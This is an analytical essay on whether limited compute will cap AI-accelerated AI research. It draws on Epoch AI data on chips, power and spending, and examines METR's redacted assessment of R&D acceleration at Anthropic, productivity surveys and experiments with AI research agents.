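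Newer figures are lower. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and You reported that the computing power sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold, as buyers rushed to get H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. The earlier figure of 3.3 includes the 2023 surge, so 2.5 is the better guide to current growth.

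The stock of computing power was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s at the start of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. It had tripled during 2025, whereas *AI 2027* had forecast growth by a factor of 2.25 a year.

Leading AI companies' computing power has grown faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's grew around fourfold in both 2024 and 2025. A company can outpace the total for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. If it started with 10% and grew fourfold a year while the world's stock grew 2.5 times a year, it would own every chip in about five years.

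The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Epoch AI's measure of this capacity, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips, rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power rose 2.6-fold. If this continues, AI research labour will grow faster than the compute available for many kinds of experiment, making a shortage of experiments more likely.

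The largest AI data centres have grown as fast as the total stock of computing power. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 1 held the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, held the equivalent of 300,000 by June 2025. The largest is now SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, listed at about 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking.

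Adding computing power takes a lot of money. Tom's Hardware reported after first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than the year before. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold while spending grows 1.77-fold, each dollar buys about 40% more computing than a year earlier. This estimate is rough because the spending also covers buildings and equipment unrelated to AI.

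### Memory, power, equipment and money

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so demand is not limiting growth in the stock of computing power.

In 2025, the bottlenecks in chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. High-bandwidth memory is the stack of memory chips that feeds a model's parameters to the processor, and packaging joins the two. An extra processor factory would therefore have done little to increase output that year.

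Factory equipment could be the next constraint if memory and packaging catch up. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and it sells only a few dozen a year. AI could help ASML design a better machine, but somebody would still have to build it and install it in a factory.

Electric power is a constraint on using chips as well as making them. Epoch AI found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year from 2019 to 2025. If the power needs of the largest site doubled every year from now on, they would reach almost 8 gigawatts in three years, about the output of eight large nuclear reactors. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a report in The Economist cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Projects cancelled over three years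 were worth $85 billion, which is small compared with the $725 billion of spending planned for a single year.

Money may also become harder to find. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, use savings or find outside investors. If the four largest spenders kept raising their spending by 77% a year, they would spend about $7 trillion in 2030, nearly a quarter of current annual US GDP. Cunningham and colleagues call this problem running "out of GDP". Spending can keep growing that fast only if AI makes the economy much larger.

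### How much a growing stock raises a ceiling

In the production function with equal weights and ρ = −0.5, even unlimited labour makes research at most four times faster with today's experimental compute. That limit rises in proportion to experimental compute, and the table shows how quickly it would rise at each of Epoch AI's growth rates. The last column assumes that only near-frontier experiments count and that the largest training runs grow 4.5 times a year, the middle of the long-run range that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

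| Years from now | Ceiling if compute grows 3.3× a year | Ceiling if compute grows 2.5× a year | Near-frontier experiments only, compute growing 3.3× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 13 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 44 | 25 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 144 | 63 | 1.6 |

If the ceiling depends on raw compute, its exact height matters little, because the difference between a ceiling of 4 and one of 16 equals about 14 months of chip growth at 3.3 times a year. If it depends instead on how many near-frontier experiments can be run, it falls even as the number of chips rises, because the number each experiment needs rises faster. A company could stop the fall by letting its largest runs grow more slowly.

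Growth in compute does not by itself make progress accelerate. Research effort at AI companies already roughly triples each year, and that growth sustains today's pace of progress because ideas keep getting harder to find. If automation raised research effort to the limit set by compute, and compute then grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, effort would jump once and then grow about as fast as it does now. Progress would surge and then settle back towards today's pace. For progress to keep accelerating in this case, compute growth would have to speed up.

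### Paying for chips with better AI

Revenue could provide that extra growth. In the economic loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a company with more capable AI earns more money and buys more chips, which it uses to improve the AI by training larger models, testing ideas or running more AI researchers. Wider use of AI also produces more data.

Individual companies are already in this loop. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Cunningham and colleagues say that AI companies still fund their spending largely with investors' money. Investors who expect high revenue can speed up the loop by paying for chips in advance, but they can also stop it if they change their minds.

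Cunningham and colleagues add the economic routes to the strength of the software loop:

software loop + route through training compute and data + route through research compute > 1

Their calibration gives the software loop a strength of about 0.6, so the economic routes would have to supply the other 0.4. They leave estimating that contribution to future work, but their formula allows a rough estimate. If compute has a weight of two thirds in research and data plays no part, each extra ECI point would have to increase purchases of new chips by about 4%. They put AI companies' revenue growth at around threefold a year. If models gained 16 points in a year, revenue would grow by about 7% per point, which is above the 4% threshold.

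This estimate is probably much too generous. It attributes all revenue growth to better models, including sales to customers who were slow to adopt older ones. It also assumes that 1% more revenue buys 1% more new chips. One company can do that by outbidding others, but when every company tries it and chip factories are at capacity, prices rise instead.

For the world as a whole, AI would have to raise economic output, and so far its effect has been small. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

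The economic loop is slower than the software loop because customers have to adopt and pay for a better model before the company can order more chips, and the chips then need factories, buildings and power. The loop would speed up with faster adoption, investors willing to provide money before the revenue arrives, quicker permits, robots that could build factories and data centres, and chip designs that get more computing power out of the same factories. Even small delays in releasing models would slow revenue growth, so safety rules and political opposition could slow the growth of compute by delaying releases.

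### If the growth of compute slows

If past software progress depended on ever more compute, it should slow when chip growth slows. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn this objection into a model. An AI's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and better algorithms come from experimental compute alone. In the long run:

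growth of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth of experimental compute

Here λ measures how strongly the rate of discovery responds to more experimental compute, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, algorithmic efficiency does too, and so the horizon grows half as fast.

The last step requires each 1% increase in training compute to lengthen the horizon by a fixed percentage at every scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families. The gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models, perhaps partly because of how developers balanced model size against data. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the test decisive.

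Under OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach an 80% success rate seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer for the 80% target because more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

These forecasts leave out research labour, so they rule out a software intelligence explosion from the start. An appendix adds labour in the Cobb–Douglas form, where it can partly replace experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, compute growth halves, and the growth of AI labour doubles, then research effort grows at 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 2 = 1 times its old rate. Algorithms therefore improve as fast as before, and only the growth of training compute slows. But AI labour runs on chips too, so it could grow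 this fast only through better software or a larger share of the chips. The extra labour would also help much less if labour and experiments are strong complements.

A second reply is that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for algorithms that suit small training runs, as Cunningham and colleagues say academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but measured gains have been slower at small scale than at the frontier, so looking for such algorithms might not restore the earlier pace of progress.

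Recent data do not fit very well with the strict version of the objection, in which AI progress is exactly proportional to growth in computing power. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days when measured only from 2023, even though growth in the computing power sold each quarter slowed after 2023. This is a reason to doubt the strict version but not to dismiss the objection, because leading companies' own compute may have grown at a different rate and reinforcement learning may have provided a one-time boost.

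### The distance to physical limits

Davidson and colleagues estimate how far each of the three loops could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits. They call their work a rough research note and exclude human constraints such as regulation.

| Source of improvement | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10 trillion times |
| Better chips of the present kind | about 200 times |
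| Better chips, up to the limit for ordinary computation | about 1 million times or more |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 300,000 times |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | up to a further billion times |

The software estimate compares AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, and Davidson and colleagues guessed, before GPT-6 existed, that training it would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, people learn with 100,000 times less computation. They multiply this by another 10,000 to a trillion because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible algorithms. The middle of the resulting range is about 10^13. If training such a model actually took 10^27 operations, the estimate would be a hundred times lower.

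The estimate for chips has a firmer basis: Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Davidson and colleagues assume that each operation erases about ten bits, which allows about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. Reversible computing might exceed this limit because it avoids erasing information.

The estimate for the number of chips starts from AI's share of the world's electricity, which is estimated at 0.1% to 0.3%. It assumes that this share could rise a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could supply around 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now.

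Physical limits on software would therefore leave room for an enormous software intelligence explosion, but we can't infer its speed from them. Hardware could reach practical limits much sooner. Improving chips of the present kind 200-fold and giving AI 100 times its current share of today's electricity would allow about 20,000 times as much computing. If the stock of computing power grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3.3 a year, it would reach that level in 8 to 11 years. AI would then use 10% to 30% of the electricity the world now generates, and further growth would require a different kind of chip or far more power.

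## What the records of AI laboratories show so far

Most of the data that would show how much compute limits research is internal to AI companies. Anthropic let staff from the evaluation organisation METR examine some of its data while they worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They published their findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

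### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the report at length, says the records METR could use included benchmark scores for unreleased models, past estimates of algorithmic efficiency, training compute, headcount, staff surveys, and Anthropic's spending on inference for its AI agents. Anthropic gave METR free tokens but no money. One member of the METR team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

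METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that other ways of analysing the same benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. *Bot Mutiny* gives METR's two possible explanations for this lower figure: Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The first would matter a lot because the estimate is a ratio. If scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio is 1.9. If the true earlier rate was 13.6 points, the ratio is only 1.4, even though the later rate is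 the same. METR thinks the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. In the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 times before METR added its newest data. Thezvi concedes that, with only the public models, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic put that model about 5.8 points above the earlier trend, but put the later Claude Opus 4.7 only about one point above.

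A single estimate of 1.9 also can't show whether progress is still accelerating, because it only compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after. The pace may have doubled once and then stayed level, whereas self-sustaining acceleration would require it to keep rising. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reposts the report in German. But a year of scores from a handful of models is very little evidence for such a change.

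METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80% estimate is right, the pace of progress without the other causes would be about 1.7 times the old one.

One such cause could be a better training method that people found without AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. An invention like that can make scores rise faster for a year or two even if AI did none of the research.

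### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report and used this right extensively. METR had submitted about 100 pages. It says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it obvious reasons to care how its research appeared.

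The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which makes it the most important part of the report for anyone interested in compute. METR says publicly that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It adds that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view.

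Outsiders can't check the basic facts behind this conclusion, including how long Anthropic's researchers wait for chips, how large a trial has to be before anyone trusts it, and whether the number of near-frontier experiments is going up or down. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this midway.

A shortage of experimental compute can slow research considerably without preventing progress. METR's finding is evidence against a hard limit in the next year, but much weaker evidence against a slowdown.

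METR also did not observe a company with a fixed stock of chips, since Anthropic's spending on compute has risen steeply. If experimental compute was growing quickly throughout the assessment, both sides of the debate would expect no bottleneck.

### Twelve times the productivity, twice the pace

Employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express. A few months earlier, with Claude Mythos 5, they had reported about half that. If people get 12 times as much done but models improve only 1.9 times as fast, most of the productivity gain is not translating into faster model improvement, and a shortage of chips is an obvious possible cause.

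Amdahl's law and a power law both fit the two numbers:

1.9 = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / 12), so p ≈ 0.52

1.9 = 12^x, so x ≈ 0.26

On the first reading, AI speeds up about half of the work and leaves the rest at its old speed. On the second, each 1% gain in productivity makes progress about 0.26% faster. The table shows how both results change with the assumed pace.

| Figure for the pace | Pace | Share of work sped up (p) | Exponent (x) |
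|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's judgement | 1.3 | 25% | 0.11 |
| Only the part METR credits to AI | 1.7 | 46% | 0.22 |
| AECI estimate | 1.9 | 52% | 0.26 |
| Software progress alone | 2.8 | 70% | 0.41 |
| High end of METR's judgement | 3 | 73% | 0.44 |

The software row estimates the contribution of better algorithms alone, because AECI scores also rise when a company uses more training compute. Suppose each supplied half of the earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume, and training compute kept growing at its old rate. Software must then account for all of the extra 0.9, so its contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.4, or 2.8 times its earlier rate. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because more productive researchers can improve the software directly but can't make chips arrive sooner.

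The two formulas fit today's numbers equally well, and METR's data can't show which is right. But the formulas give different predictions for larger productivity gains. Amdahl's law predicts that if staff became 120 times as productive, the pace would rise only from 1.9 to about 2.05, and that it couldn't exceed 2.1 however productive they became. The power law predicts that the same 120-fold gain would raise the pace to 3.4.

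Neither p nor x measures a compute bottleneck, because both would have the same values if Anthropic had unlimited chips and the gain were lost for some other reason.

The figure of 12 may be too high. It comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

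People may also mean speed when they say productivity. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the value of the work rose only 1.4 to 2 times. If the same relationship between speed and value held at higher speeds, working 12 times as fast would correspond to 2.1 to 4.8 times the value. That alone could explain most of the gap, even without a shortage of chips.

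Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a stricter test for such claims. If AI makes a company's staff four times as productive, the company should be just as happy to have no AI at all but technical employees who do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. According to the post, it is very unlikely that Anthropic's earlier claim of a fourfold gain met this standard. The test would be much harder to meet for a twelvefold gain.

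The two figures also cover different periods. The twelvefold gain is for October 2026, while the 1.9 is an average over the year before, when staff used weaker models for most of the time. If their average gain over that year was fivefold, the exponent would be 0.40 instead of 0.26. A better research tool also takes months to produce a better model, because researchers have to train the model first.

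Even a true 12-fold speedup would bring diminishing returns. Suppose a researcher works through ideas in order of promise, and the second is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Doing 12 ideas in the time one used to take would yield only 3.1 times the value. More chips wouldn't change that unless they led to better ideas.

People also have to direct and check all this work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for the agents' output. If so, Anthropic would gain more from agents that need less checking than from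 more chips. It could also have plenty of idle AI labour without being short of compute for experiments.

The production functions from earlier in the debate show why the gap is such weak evidence. If labour really did rise 12-fold with no extra compute, research would speed up 2.3 times with a weight of one third on labour and no ceiling, and 2.4 times with equal weights and a ceiling of 4. A company could see research going about twice as fast in either case. The predictions differ clearly only with far more labour, such as a thousand times today's amount, when the speedups would be 10 times and 3.8 times.

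Hidden growth in compute could mean that the bottleneck is tighter than the figures suggest. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but experimental compute is separate. Tadepalli argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that it matters a great deal. In his formula, tripling research compute relative to the old trend makes software progress about 1.6 times faster with no help from AI. If research compute did grow that much, labour contributed less than METR's 80% suggests.

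The amount of code people merge is a measure of productivity that doesn't depend on their opinions of their own work. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each day means coding agents alone made researchers more than twice as productive. In the simplest model with these assumptions, giving coding a weight of one half multiplies productivity by 2.8, and a weight of one third multiplies it by exactly 2.

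The argument also counts against a very strict bottleneck in the rest of a researcher's job. If other work took half the time and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, faster coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise means either the limit was looser than this or much of the code was not worth writing.

The second possibility is a serious one. Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, although Anthropic itself warns against reading the figure that way. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's post describes a case, unrelated to compute, where people could test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

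### Anthropic's own estimates

In an August risk report, Anthropic judged that AI had made AI research at the company significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga (2026). The company was less confident in this judgement than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further gains.

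METR also saw a private version of that report, in which Anthropic was less certain. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below 2 and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. Yet Anthropic also called it plausible in the private version that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic could accurately describe that as less than 2, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

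Anthropic uses the pace of its research as a warning sign for dangerous acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also thinks the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

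In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace. This can be reconciled with METR's figure of 1.9, which is slightly below 2 and has a confidence interval that extends well to either side. METR also had data from models that finished training as late as October. In addition, a change that started only a year earlier and was partly due to a single large jump may not count as "sustained".

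The two organisations may also be using different baselines. In August, Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, when AI was already helping a little. If AI made research 10% faster in that period, a pace 1.7 times as fast as that period's is about 1.9 times the pace without AI.

METR's estimates also rose over the autumn. For the release of Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days and five tasks to assess how the model might affect AI research at Anthropic. One task was a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR then estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to thezvi. It had much better access when it made its higher estimate in November.

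In his November statement, McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how the company stands against its safety policy. An analysis that reported growth in both experimental compute and scores would be more useful here than another estimate of the pace.

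### Research that failed with money left over

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by helping people. It does not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described early signs that this could change soon. The July 2026 experiment with unpublished research questions suggests that AI still lacks the ability to choose good hypotheses, since the agents managed the engineering but chose poor ones.

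In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two papers, along with six days and $3,000 of model use. The agents wrote their own papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' work and rejected both papers. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result.

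The agents had used less than half of their budget. The unspent money would have bought at least 60 million more output tokens at $25 per million, so a shortage of inference compute can't explain the failures. More tokens help little if an agent doesn't notice that its approach has failed.

Poor judgement could also make a compute bottleneck worse, because testing bad ideas wastes compute. At Anthropic, people still choose the direction of research, which would help explain why the same generation of models can be so useful there but fail when working alone. As AI does more research without people, the pace will depend more on whether its judgement improves.

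Two papers are not much evidence, though, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with someone else's answer. The $3,000 was for model use, so we can't tell from the unspent part whether the agents would have benefited from larger trial runs.

### Counting discoveries

Counting discoveries shows more directly than benchmarks or polls whether research is speeding up. In an August 2026 study listed in METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had accelerated them.

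These three fields are useful for testing whether compute limits research because they need different amounts of it. A mathematician can check a proof with very few chips. Someone looking for a security flaw has to run software, but usually not for long. New algorithms for training AI may need large trial runs. If discoveries sped up in the first two fields but not in the third, a shortage of compute for experiments would be a good explanation. If they sped up equally in all three, the claim that compute is a strong bottleneck would be harder to defend.

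Even then, counts of discoveries can mislead. More people may be searching because AI has made it easier, and they may report minor findings that nobody would have written up before. Each minor finding adds as much to the total as a major one. In AI research, the counts also omit whatever companies keep secret, which probably includes their best training methods.

Another METR study shows that a good score does not guarantee a useful result. It found that the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the AI agents' code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. AECI has a similar weakness, because it relies on tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports METR's own warning that the acceleration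 might not extend to messier tasks.

Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research abilities were also getting harder to measure as the models improved.

### Alarm and scepticism

The record alarms thezvi, who says that a twofold speed-up puts Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. He says a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until AI can fully drive its own improvement, and he sees no clear bottleneck. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic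 acceleration".

The result surprised people who had expected less, which is the best argument for this side. Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. METR's staff had also thought a large acceleration unlikely, because of diminishing returns and because progress had depended on growing compute. Most who worked on the assessment changed their minds after seeing the internal data. They had doubted a large acceleration for much the same reasons that underlie the compute objection, so their change of mind counts against the strictest versions of that objection, in which extra labour achieves almost nothing.

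But the extrapolations assume what they need to show. Claude could lead a rising share of research without progress speeding up in proportion, because it may be taking over the easier tasks first. The tasks left to people could then limit the overall pace, as Amdahl's law describes. A doubled pace also doesn't imply that the loop can sustain itself. By one calibration, that would require each extra ECI point to raise research effort by about 15%, and METR's public figures don't include the increase per point.

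A sceptic can accept nearly everything METR published and still expect little more acceleration. Such a sceptic would say that reasoning models and one unusually good model account for a large part of the change, that Anthropic's slow early years make the rest look bigger than it is, and that the true figure is closer to 1.4. The gains are largest on tasks with clear answers. Evidence from outside Anthropic is also mixed. OpenAI reports a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute its coding models use, but Naam found little recent improvement in how well OpenAI's models do real research tasks.

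Supporters of this reading have to explain the interviews and internal evidence that persuaded METR's staff, but neither they nor the people who find that evidence alarming can see it. Brinsa's complaint that the public received a verdict without the evidence applies to both groups.

Data from future models may not quickly show whether Amdahl's law or the power law fits better, either. Suppose staff at Anthropic doubled their reported productivity again, to 24 times. Amdahl's law, fitted to today's figures, predicts a pace of 1.98 times the old one, and the power law predicts 2.27. These predictions differ by 0.29, and METR's confidence interval is more than four times as wide as that.
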